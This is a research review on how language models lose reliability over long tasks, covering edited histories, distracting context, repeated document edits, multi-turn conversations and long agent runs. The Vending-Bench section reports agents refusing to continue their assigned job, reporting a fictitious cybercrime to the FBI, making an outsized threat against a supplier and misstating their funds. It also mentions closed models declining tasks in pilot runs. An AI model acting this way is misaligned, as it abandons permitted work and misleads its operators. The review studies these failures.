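One training experiment is relevant to exposure bias. With three mistakes planted in the history, Qwen3-4B averaged 46% on tests of social reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 47%, while reinforcement learning on histories that contained mistakes raised it to 65%. Two other small models showed the same pattern. This suggests that rewards alone don't fix the problem, and that a model has to see mistakes in training to learn not to follow them. But the gains did not reliably extend to repairing the model's own wrong answers over several attempts.

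### Long input or competing input

The decline that remains when the history is correct looks like an effect of length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports the most direct test of this. The researchers put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between a piece of evidence and a question, then hid the filler from the model. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% for both models tested, a Llama and a Mistral. The added distance seemed to be the only possible cause.

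*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) challenges that reading. A model uses each token's position, and hiding thousands of tokens leaves a jump in the positions that does not occur in training. Liu placed a fact such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and compared hidden filler with the same filler left visible. At the full length, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code in 96% to 99% of trials with visible filler but in only about half with hidden filler, so hiding the filler caused the drop.

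What hurt most was text that resembled the answer. When Liu filled the same space with similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The arithmetic of attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs earlier tokens, makes this plausible. The share of attention that goes to the right fact is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ_j exp(s_j))

where s* is the score of that fact and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Suppose the fact scores 10 and there are 1,000 filler tokens that each score 0. The fact keeps 96% of the attention. Add a single rival that also scores 10, and its share drops to 49%.

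Across more than 126,000 trials on five models, the measured share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance the models lost, while length explained at most 8%. Liu did not intervene on attention, so this is a correlation. The main experiments also used only one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and length may matter more for other kinds of work. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, adding 4,096 tokens of neutral text barely changed Qwen2.5-1.5B's score, but adding the same amount of blank space cut it from 59% to 36%.

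The distinction between length and competition matters in a long run because the text that builds up is rarely neutral. It consists of old balances, outdated versions of a file and plans that the agent has dropped. In the running-sum task, the context at turn 100 holds 99 earlier totals in the same format as the one the model needs. They compete with the latest total even if all were correct when the model wrote them. The similarity of these totals could therefore be causing the errors that seem to come from the length of the context.

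Serval's ledger results support the same conclusion. Without inserted text, Qwen3-8B never lost count in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant prose and a list of made-up record codes before each new record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, even though the insertion made the prompt at step 100 only about 14% longer. Zhao's arithmetic chains are also consistent with this, since most of the performance drop came from 144 extra tokens of numbers.

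### Whether the number of steps does harm by itself

A model's weights stay fixed during a run, so it does not tire, and its only record of the previous steps is what they left in its context. Step count can therefore raise the error rate only through something that accumulates, such as old text, old mistakes or facts to keep track of.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers a formula for this. It assumes that a model gradually loses its grip on results it produced many steps ago, so that the chance of an error at step d, given no error so far, is

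ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ is the rate at which attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of its own earlier results. The paper puts L in the hundreds of steps at most, far below the 100,000 or so tokens that the context window holds, and finds that the error rate rises by about 0.001 per step. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives approximately

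P(success) = exp(−ε₀d − γd² / 2L)

Because of the squared term, success would fall to one half after about 37 steps even if ε₀ were zero. Halving the rate of increase would extend that to only about 53 steps, whereas halving a constant error rate would double the number of steps. The paper also found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, and this self-conditioning adds to the increase. But text length and the number of steps grow together in this model as well, so the formula does not identify which of them is responsible.

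In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026), Mittal tried to separate them by testing nine mostly small or old models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama models with as few as 1 billion parameters. The models kept account balances, followed a variable through a series of assignments, edited strings or used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. For the first three tasks, Mittal compared three ways of presenting the same operations. In the natural version, one instruction arrived per turn and the full history stayed in the context. In the compressed version, the software kept only recent history and a carried-over state. In the padded version, all the instructions arrived at once.

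Doubling the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% in the natural version and 33% in the padded one, which is no real difference. In the compressed version, it cut them by 50%. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline.

The compressed version doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because compression removed the agent's own earlier work as well as shortening the context. An agent that loses notes it still needs will do worse however short its context is. This also explains why cutting the history hurt here but helped in the running-sum task, where the deleted turns contained nothing the model needed.

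The paper also reports that step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal adds that agents rarely recovered after a first error, which could explain the drop. If a step counts as wrong whenever it builds on a wrong value, accuracy will fall through a run even if the agent makes new mistakes at a constant rate.

Some of the paper's arithmetic is wrong. It gives an average step reliability of 0.61 and uses the p^t formula to project a success rate of 42% at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. But 0.61^8 is about 0.02, and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. No single reliability value fits both projections, since 42% at eight steps requires 0.90 and 24% at a hundred steps requires 0.986. Mittal may have averaged separate projections for easy and hard tasks, which would give a slowly falling curve like the mixtures in the previous section. Either way, the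 projections can't be used to predict how a particular agent would perform.

The measured success rates don't depend on that calculation. On the tool task, seven of the nine models were perfect at two links, although the text describes eight as at or near the ceiling. At 16 links, none did better than 33%. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 100% at four links to 13% at 16. The samples are small, and one model improved between four and 16 links, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the overall drop is too large to be noise. Two other findings also hold. Cutting an agent's history can make it less reliable, and success fell about as steeply when all the instructions came in one prompt, with no earlier replies for the model to imitate.

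Models can sometimes complete far more than sixteen steps without a fatal error. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it exactly right, which implies about one fatal error per 400 steps. Another 71 runs never produced a code, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had abandoned.

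gpt-oss-120b succeeded far less often when the software stopped feeding its earlier reasoning back to it. Moving the same words into the model's visible replies did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. This fits poorly with the idea that Qwen3 models resist self-conditioning because their old reasoning disappears. For gpt-oss-120b, the old reasoning seems to have served as working memory, so whether keeping it helps or hurts depends on the model and the task.

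### Losing track of the world

Longer tasks often involve more things to remember as well as more steps. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) kept the limit at 40 steps to isolate the effect of having more things to remember. Their main task was a puzzle in which an agent moved objects between rooms and containers. They varied how many rooms, containers and objects the agent had to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and how many conditions each move depended on (1, 2, 4 or 6), and ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times. After every step, the agent updated a written description of the world, which the software compared with the true state.

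Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track, did worse with 10 and always failed with 20 or more. A finer scan, with one condition per move, put the boundary at about 14. The boundary was about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o mini had the highest boundary even though it is smaller and weaker than GPT-4o, which does not fit the paper's claim that stronger models collapse later.

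In 71% to 78% of the collapsed runs near the boundary, across three kinds of task and two models, the agent's written picture of the world had become mostly wrong before the agent tried its first impossible action, typically two steps before. The design partly guarantees this order, because the part of the agent that chooses actions works from that picture. Still, checking the picture could give a short warning before the agent acts on it.

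Small errors adding up can produce such a sudden drop, although Song and Cai argue that they should produce a gradual decline. Over 40 steps, a step accuracy of 99.5% gives an 82% chance of success, and 95% gives 13%. If doubling the number of objects lowers step accuracy that much, success will collapse between two neighbouring settings without any special threshold, so the collapse need not be a different kind of failure. The drop is real for these agents, but Song and Cai chose this puzzle for their main tests partly because a pilot had already shown a large drop between neighbouring settings.

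The error rate can also rise because the model has more to remember, even if it is no worse at any given question. In Serval's ledger, the model had to say whether it had seen each record's code before. Its chance of a first error on this task rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. But when a code had last appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The extra errors in the second half came from codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier, many of which could only come up late in the run, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as old. By then it had hundreds of earlier codes to confuse the new ones with.

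### Which causes the experiments separate

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they held fixed | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, edited histories | Share of wrong answers in the history | Turn number and format | Little, for this task |
| Sinha and colleagues, correct history | Turn number | No earlier errors | Length, steps taken and competing old totals |
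| Cheng and colleagues | Wrong solutions in the context | The problem | A model's own errors and those of others |
| Liu | Kind of filler | Length and position of the fact | Nothing about chains of steps |
| *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* | Presentation and amount of history | Number of operations | Shorter context and lost work |
| Song and Cai | Things to track and conditions per move | Limit of 40 steps | Amount to remember and length of the written picture |

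Only the experiments that edited the model's history cleanly isolate one of the three causes. They show that earlier errors make later ones more likely in models that answer without reasoning. None of these studies restarted a model at step 100 with the correct state and an empty history. If the error rate then fell back to its first-step level, the accumulated text would have caused the increase, and a clean restart would fix it. If it stayed high, the later steps must be harder in themselves, and cleaning up the context would not help.

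## Long documents and long conversations

The running sums and ledgers in the previous section required a number or a short update at each step. People more often want a long text, repeated edits to a file, or help over many messages. An error can persist in all three. In a long text, it stays in the output that the model continues from. In repeated editing, it stays in the file, even if every edit starts in a new session. In a conversation, it stays in the history alongside everything the user says afterwards.

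### Working through a long file

Suppose a company gives a model a ledger of several thousand lines and asks for the same ledger with a total on every line. Each line is easy, but the output is as long as the input, and the model must not lose its place. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on this kind of work. The files contained sums to complete, short lists of identifiers to sort, code words to look up or tables to rearrange. A program checked every record for an exact match. At the longest setting, nominally 128,000 tokens, a model read about 65,000 tokens and had to write about 61,000.

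Average accuracy per record fell by 62.8% in relative terms between the 4,000-token and 128,000-token settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of the seven models throughout, fell from 91% to 55%, Qwen3.5-122B from 88% to 44%, and Falcon-H1 from 72% to under 4%.

Somebody has to check and repair any ledger that contains errors, so a business may care more about how many files come out perfect. Each model received 240 files at the longest setting. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 without an error, Qwen3.5-122B completed 11, Qwen3.5-35B completed two, and the other four models completed none. DeepSeek's 41 is far more than the average accuracy would suggest. A file can hold thousands of records, and if each had an independent 55% chance of being right, practically no file would be perfect. Some files were perfect because the results were so uneven. At this length, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 96% of the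 sums right but only 26% of the table entries.

Much of the loss seems to come from models losing their place. In some files every record had a number, while in others the model had to work out from the surrounding text which record came next. At the longest setting, removing the numbers cut accuracy by 64% for sorting and 66% for looking up words, but by only 16% for sums. Sums may have suffered less because the model copies each one out before answering it, which helps it keep track of its position. On the unnumbered sorting files, models often sorted a list of identifiers correctly, but the identifiers did not belong at that position.

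The scoring accounts for part of this effect. Without record numbers, the program matches the tenth line of output to the tenth line of input, so a model that skips one line is marked wrong on nearly every later line. In the numbered files, a skipped record counts as only one error.

Willette and colleagues also told the models not to think and switched reasoning off where they could. Judging by the running-sum task, the results probably understate what the same models can do with reasoning on. The researchers report no figures for the leading commercial models, because in pilot runs closed models often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. Stopping early is also a failure to produce a long output, but it is much easier to notice than a ledger that slips by one line halfway through.

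### Answers that never end

A model can also fail by never stopping. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced RIKER, a benchmark that generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from a database of invented facts, so the tester knows the right answer to every question in advance. Most answers are short, such as the number of leases a landlord holds. Roig recorded how often a model instead reached its output limit of at least 25,000 tokens, which usually means it was stuck in a loop.

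The table gives these rates for questions that require a model to combine facts from many documents.

| Model | 32,000 tokens of input | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.3% | 11.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0% | 0.3% | 13.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

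Of the 11 models that Roig tested with 200,000-token inputs, five produced endless output in more than 10% of their answers and three never did. One of those three, Llama 4 Maverick, avoided it on only one type of hardware. On two other types, it produced endless output in every answer, so the set-up caused the failure there, not the length of the input.

A long input is not enough to cause a loop. Questions about a single document rarely triggered one, even when the model had hundreds of documents in its context. Questions that span many documents lead the model to write a list, which is already repetitive.

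Temperature has a large effect on loops. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) extended RIKER to 35 open-weight models at four temperatures. With 128,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B failed to stop in 14% of its answers at temperature zero but only 2% at temperature one. For GLM-4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rate fell from 2.6% to 0.05%. These rates cover every kind of question, so they cannot be compared with those in the table.

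At temperature zero, a model has no way out once the likeliest token continues the loop. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a mathematical account of what happens at higher temperatures, tested mostly on small models. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, so the barrier to leaving the loop grows with the number of cycles c:

Δ_c = Δ₁ + γ ln c

Here Δ₁ is the barrier in the first cycle and γ sets how fast it grows. If the barrier is roughly the gap in score between repeating and doing something else, the chance of leaving in cycle c is roughly proportional to

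exp(−Δ_c / T) = exp(−Δ₁ / T) × c^(−γ/T)

When the temperature T is above γ, the sum of these chances grows without limit over the cycles, so the model is certain to leave eventually. When T is below γ, the sum is finite, and the model may never leave. For example, if γ is 1, T is 0.5 and the model has a 5% chance of leaving in the first cycle, the chance falls to 1.25% in the second cycle and 0.56% in the third, and about 92% of such loops never end. Within the family of models tested, larger models stayed coherent over a wider range of temperatures but had more difficulty leaving an exact loop.

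Raising the temperature can reduce endless answers but also lower accuracy. When Roig raised GLM-4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 at 200,000 tokens, the number of endless answers fell from 184 to 4 out of about 4,200, and accuracy fell from 37% to 27%.

GLM-4.6 also had a separate problem at that length. In the follow-up study, its overall accuracy was 93% at 32,000 tokens, 86% at 128,000 and 38% at 200,000. When a question concerned something that did not exist in the documents, the model made up an answer 7% of the time at the shortest length and 72% at the longest. Qwen3-Next-80B lost only 11 points of accuracy over the same range, so long inputs don't cause this collapse in every model. These tests also can't isolate the effect of length, because the number of similar documents that could be mistaken for the right one grew along with the input. Roig's shortest set had 110 documents and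 the longest had 637, all of the same few types.

### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning is also a form of long output, and *LongCoT* tests it with 2,500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem is short to state and has an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes a network of dependent steps and tens or hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. The leading models could handle each step by itself, but when the benchmark came out, the best scores were 9.8% for GPT 5.2 and 6.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

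A model can score this low even when it gets nearly every step right. Under the p^t formula, a model with 97.7% step accuracy completes a 100-step chain about 9.8% of the time. Matching that score on a 1,000-step chain requires about 99.8% step accuracy. A modest reduction in errors could therefore raise the score a lot. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, so the figures are a baseline for measuring progress rather than a current limit.

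The benchmark's designers reasonably attribute the failures to the length of the reasoning, because each step is easy on its own. But the same step may be harder inside a long problem, as in Zhao's arithmetic chains.

Models show a similar decline on logic puzzles, after far fewer steps. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, gave eight reasoning models problems that require a chain of deductions. All eight did no better than chance once the chains were long enough, and most failed beyond a depth of ten. The hardest problems combined a depth of 22 with 62,000 tokens of context, so the amount of text may have contributed to the failures. *SokoBench* tests models on simplified versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and finds that planning gets consistently worse when a solution needs more than 25 moves.

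A depth of ten and a plan of 25 moves involve far fewer steps than the 196 tool calls that gpt-oss-120b sometimes completed without a fatal error in the MD5 experiment. The MD5 procedure fixed every step in advance, whereas in a deduction or a puzzle the model also has to find the right step among many wrong ones. The number of dependent steps alone is therefore a poor guide to a task's difficulty.

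### Editing the same document again and again

People who ask a model for a long output usually go on to ask for several changes. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measure the damage from such editing. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs each edit with its reverse, so they don't need to write out the correct result of every edit.

One of its documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one session, a model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges those files back into a single ledger in date order. A model that did both jobs perfectly would restore the original ledger, so any difference is damage. The merged ledger, including any damage, then becomes the starting point for another pair of edits. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

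For each of the 52 fields, the researchers wrote a separate program that extracts the content and compares it, because comparing the text directly would count harmless changes as damage. For a recipe, the program treats 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg of butter as the same, but it lowers the score sharply if 200 g has become 800 g. The documents are real and 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each comes with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that aren't needed for the edits.

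All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content on average, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. Together, the 19 models preserved an average of about half. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. The researchers count a model as ready for a field if it preserves at least 98%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with code and other highly structured documents than with recipes or fiction.

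Every edit was a fresh session, so the model never saw its earlier replies, and self-conditioning on a chat history can't explain the decline. Losses still accumulate because each session starts from the document that earlier sessions damaged. This is only half of the clean restart described in the previous section, since it clears the history but keeps the damaged state. Opening a new chat does not help if the user pastes in the same corrupted file.

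### Why the decay slows down

If a model preserved the same share p of the content on every round trip, its score would fall as p^t over t round trips. The measured scores fall more slowly.

| Model | After one round trip | After ten at the same rate | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
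| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | Under 0.1% | 14.7% |

A mixture of fragile and sturdy documents would produce the same pattern even if models didn't edit more carefully as they went on, just as a mixture of hard and easy tasks can produce a falling hazard in METR's data. Suppose a fifth of the documents lose 16% of their remaining content on every round trip and the rest lose nothing. The average falls to 96.8% after one trip, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and to about 83% after ten. The loss slows because the fragile documents have less and less left to lose. Repeated edits may also contribute. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later trips reuse them, and an edit may do some of its damage only the first time.

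The decay slows, but no model levelled off in a longer test of 100 edits, and GPT 5.4's score fell below 60%.

Most of the damage also comes from occasional large losses, which the averages hide. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least ten points. These failures account for most of the total loss (86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38% of its runs, Claude 4.6 Opus in 50%, and GPT 5.4 in 55%. A typical document therefore comes through several trips nearly intact and then loses a large part in one, rather than losing 2% of its content at every trip. This means that finding no errors in the first few edits is only limited evidence that later edits will be sound.

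Early scores are also a poor guide to which model will degrade least. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip, but Kimi finished nearly 16 points ahead.

Weaker models damage documents mostly by deleting content, while the strongest models mostly alter it. Alterations are harder to catch because the document still looks complete, as a ledger would if 40 of its amounts were wrong but no entries were missing.

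In three further experiments with GPT models, longer documents, unneeded documents and tools all made the losses worse. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of a document of about 1,000 tokens, but 60% of one of about 10,000 tokens. Removing the unneeded documents raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%, although they contained nothing that interfered with the edits. This fits with Liu's results on competing text. All four models tested did worse when given tools to read files, write files and run code, by about six points on average and three for GPT 5.4. However, the tool set-up was basic, and the benchmark leaves out edits that a short program could do alone.

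### What the editing study does not claim

After the paper's title drew much discussion, the researchers responded in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work delegated with little checking between steps, not a measure of overall ability, task completion or user satisfaction. They add that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking loops and specialised tools, and that their own simple tool set-up should not be taken as representative of such systems. They also say they are not arguing against using AI in professional work.

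These are fair limits, but the note gives no figures for how much the extra checks help. It doesn't change the main result, with losses of 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 edits and less than 1% on average for Python.

A round trip shows whether the content survives, but not whether the edit was right. If a model converted the ledger to euros at the wrong exchange rate and then back at the same rate, the ledger would come back intact and the model would get a perfect score. A model could also score perfectly by changing nothing, so the researchers checked separately that models were attempting the edits. On the other hand, few people repeatedly split and merge the same ledger, so 20 edits in this test may do more damage than 20 ordinary requests.

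Progress on the benchmark has been fast. A November 2024 version of GPT 4o preserved 14.7%, and 16 months later GPT 5.4 preserved 71.5%. All the models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced the strongest of them.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Every request in DELEGATE-52 is complete, but in a conversation people often start with a vague request and add details as they think of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), the best-known study of how this affects models, compared how they do when they receive the same task whole or in pieces. ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, named it an Outstanding Paper.

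One task is a word problem in which the model has to work out the profit of a man called Josh, who buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. In the whole version, one message contains all of this. In the split version, the user first says that a friend called Josh has sold his home and asks how much he made. The purchase price, the repair bill and the rise in value follow in separate messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and chooses which piece to reveal next. The tested model may answer at any point and the software counts its best answer, so it can make several attempts in the split version but only one in the whole version.

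The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the information came in pieces, and scores fell by an average of 39% of their original value. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on arithmetic problems.

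Most of the fall in scores comes from spreading the information over several messages, rather than from the changes in wording that come with splitting a task. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models scored about 95% of what they had scored with the original wording.

### Lost ability or greater variation

Each model attempted each version of each task ten times, so the researchers could split the fall into two parts. They define a model's aptitude on a task as the 90th percentile of its scores, or roughly how well it does in its best runs. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, so it measures how much the runs differ, not how often they fail. When the information came in pieces, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On average, a model's good and bad runs at the same task were about 50 points apart.

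The paper concludes that models lose little ability in conversation and mostly become less reliable. That conclusion depends heavily on how the paper defines the two measures. On four of the six kinds of task, each run scores 100 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A model that passes all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it then passes only three runs out of ten, its unreliability rises to 100. Its aptitude would show no loss of ability, because its best runs are still right, even though the model now fails 70% of the time. The result does show that models can usually still do the task in some runs, so starting again is a sensible thing to try.

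Some of the variation may also come from the simulated user. The model receives the same message in all ten runs of the whole version, but in the split version GPT-4o-mini chooses and rephrases the pieces during the conversation. The ten split conversations therefore differ even without the tested model's own randomness.

### How much of this is about length

The study's conversations were short, although people often cite it as evidence that models get worse in long ones. Most fitted within 8,000 tokens, and the drop appeared with only two messages. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split 31 tasks into one to eight pieces. The gap between GPT-4o's best and worst runs was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew from 32 points with one piece to 65 with three, then stopped growing. Length may matter somewhat, but the largest single increase in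 GPT-4o's gap came from moving from a complete request to an incomplete one.

Models seem to fail because they answer too early. They fill in missing details with guesses, write a full solution, and then stick to it when the real details arrive. One of the researchers' tests supports this. After the last piece, the simulated user told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, repeated every piece in one list and asked it to try again, so the latest message contained everything the model needed. The model did better than before, but still worse than a model that received the same list at the start of a fresh conversation. The remaining gap must come from what was already in the history. This resembles self-conditioning, although here the model's earlier answers were often reasonable guesses.

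The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost as much performance as the others. Their replies were about a third longer on average, so they could add more assumptions and later mistake them for the user's requirements. Reasoning did protect the Qwen3 models from their earlier mistakes in the running-sum task, but that task requires no guessing. Even at temperature zero, runs of the same split task still differed by about 30 points.

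According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy fell by 33%, compared with 39% in the original test. Models improved most in Python, where some lost only 10% to 20%. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two figures seem to use different baselines. The article describes a comparison with listing all the pieces in one message, while the 39% compares with the original wording. Against the list, the original fall would have been about 36%.

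Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and believe that it understates the problem. Real users misunderstand terms, give up, or want things that can't be done. Laban also expects steeper drops when users change their minds, according to The Decoder. The simulated user never changes its mind, and by the end of each conversation it has supplied everything the model needs without contradicting itself.

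Real users might also do better than the simulated one. If the model gives a finished answer to a question they have only half asked, they can say so before it builds on that answer, whereas the simulated user moves on to the next piece. Simulations alone cannot show which effect is larger. The tasks were all in English and had answers that software could score, so the 39% figure does not carry over to brainstorming or fiction. It also does not measure whether a model keeps to its role or its rules as a conversation goes on.

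## Long runs by autonomous agents

An agent that works alone for hours has no user to correct it, and its work may go unchecked until the end. Agents fail in two ways. Some lose coherence after doing the job properly for a while. They stop, forget what they were doing or act on false assumptions about the situation. Others stay on the job throughout but do it badly because they lack skill or judgement. Both failures can lead to the same poor final score, so we need to know what happened during the run to tell them apart.

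### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describes a long job made up of easy steps. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It looks for wholesalers, orders goods by email, sets prices and sends a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine and collect the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the range of products, the weather and the day of the week. The score is the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

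A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens, most of which are the same text read many times. The agent reads the last 30,000 tokens of its history each time it acts, so about a thousand actions are enough to reach that total. For anything older, it has to rely on notes it has saved.

Each model had five runs, and one person played once, for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Units sold, lowest run |
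|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but its results varied widely between runs of the same task. It made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one. In its best run, it tracked stock and average daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. All of these models are now obsolete, but their failures are unusually well documented.

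### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the failed runs began with the same small mistake. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine. The goods might not arrive until later that day, in which case the helper reported an error. The agents then looked for an explanation, whereas a person would wait a few hours and check again.

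In Sonnet's shortest run, the model also misread the rules and concluded after ten days without sales that the business had failed. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it was closing the business. When it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. It answered an automated prompt to continue its mission by saying that the business was dead.

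Other models broke down differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had checked its storage only once, before the goods arrived, demanded $30,926.50 from the supplier over an order worth $272.50 and gave the supplier one second to pay. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. In its worst run, o3-mini started writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Self-conditioning may explain why it never returned to the correct format, since by then its history was full of calls in the wrong one.

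Misreading a delivery date is a minor error of skill. The agent loses coherence afterwards, when its statements contradict facts it could easily check and its actions no longer serve the goal. Agents rarely recovered, but a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent made some sales after working out from the date on an old email that its goods had arrived, more than 800 messages after it had declared its business a failure.

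Much of this does not show up in net worth. In the FBI run, the model reported having $476 left, which matches the lowest net worth among Sonnet's five runs. That is higher than GPT-4o's average net worth, even though GPT-4o usually sold a few hundred items. Simulated time moves only when an agent uses its tools, so an agent that refuses to continue pays no more fees.

### Whether a full memory was to blame

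The agents probably didn't break down because their context filled up. The models could read between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, but Backlund and Petersson gave them only 30,000 tokens of history, so none came near its limit. The breakdowns also don't match well with when that history filled up. Sonnet's was full after 51 days on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, long before its history filled up on day 32.

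The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.167, across nine models, between the day the history filled up and the day sales stopped. This is weak evidence because the low figure depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and did not fill its history until day 111. The paper's figures for the other eight models give a correlation of 0.81. Even this higher correlation would not show that a full history causes breakdowns, because a model that writes little per simulated day fills its history later and also gets through more days before it runs out of messages.

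The breakdowns themselves are the best evidence that the agent could go wrong without forgetting anything, because they typically began when it misread a recent email. Length may still have done some harm. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with more of its history in context, but it also broke down with only 10,000 tokens.

### A full year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a year and makes it harsher. Suppliers may overcharge or try to substitute different goods, deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, so it could no longer earn a respectable score.

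The most profitable model on the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The leading models no longer seem to break down. According to Andon Labs, they use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. The published margins of error support this. If one of five runs had ended with nothing, the standard error would be at least a quarter of the average, or about $3,900 for GPT-6 Astra, but the leaderboard lists a margin of $1,074. The same check rules out a run that ended with nothing for every model in the top ten, though some runs could still have tailed off.

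These models now differ mainly in business skill. Andon Labs says the best ones find good prices, either by bargaining hard or by switching suppliers. Epoch AI, a research group, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made.

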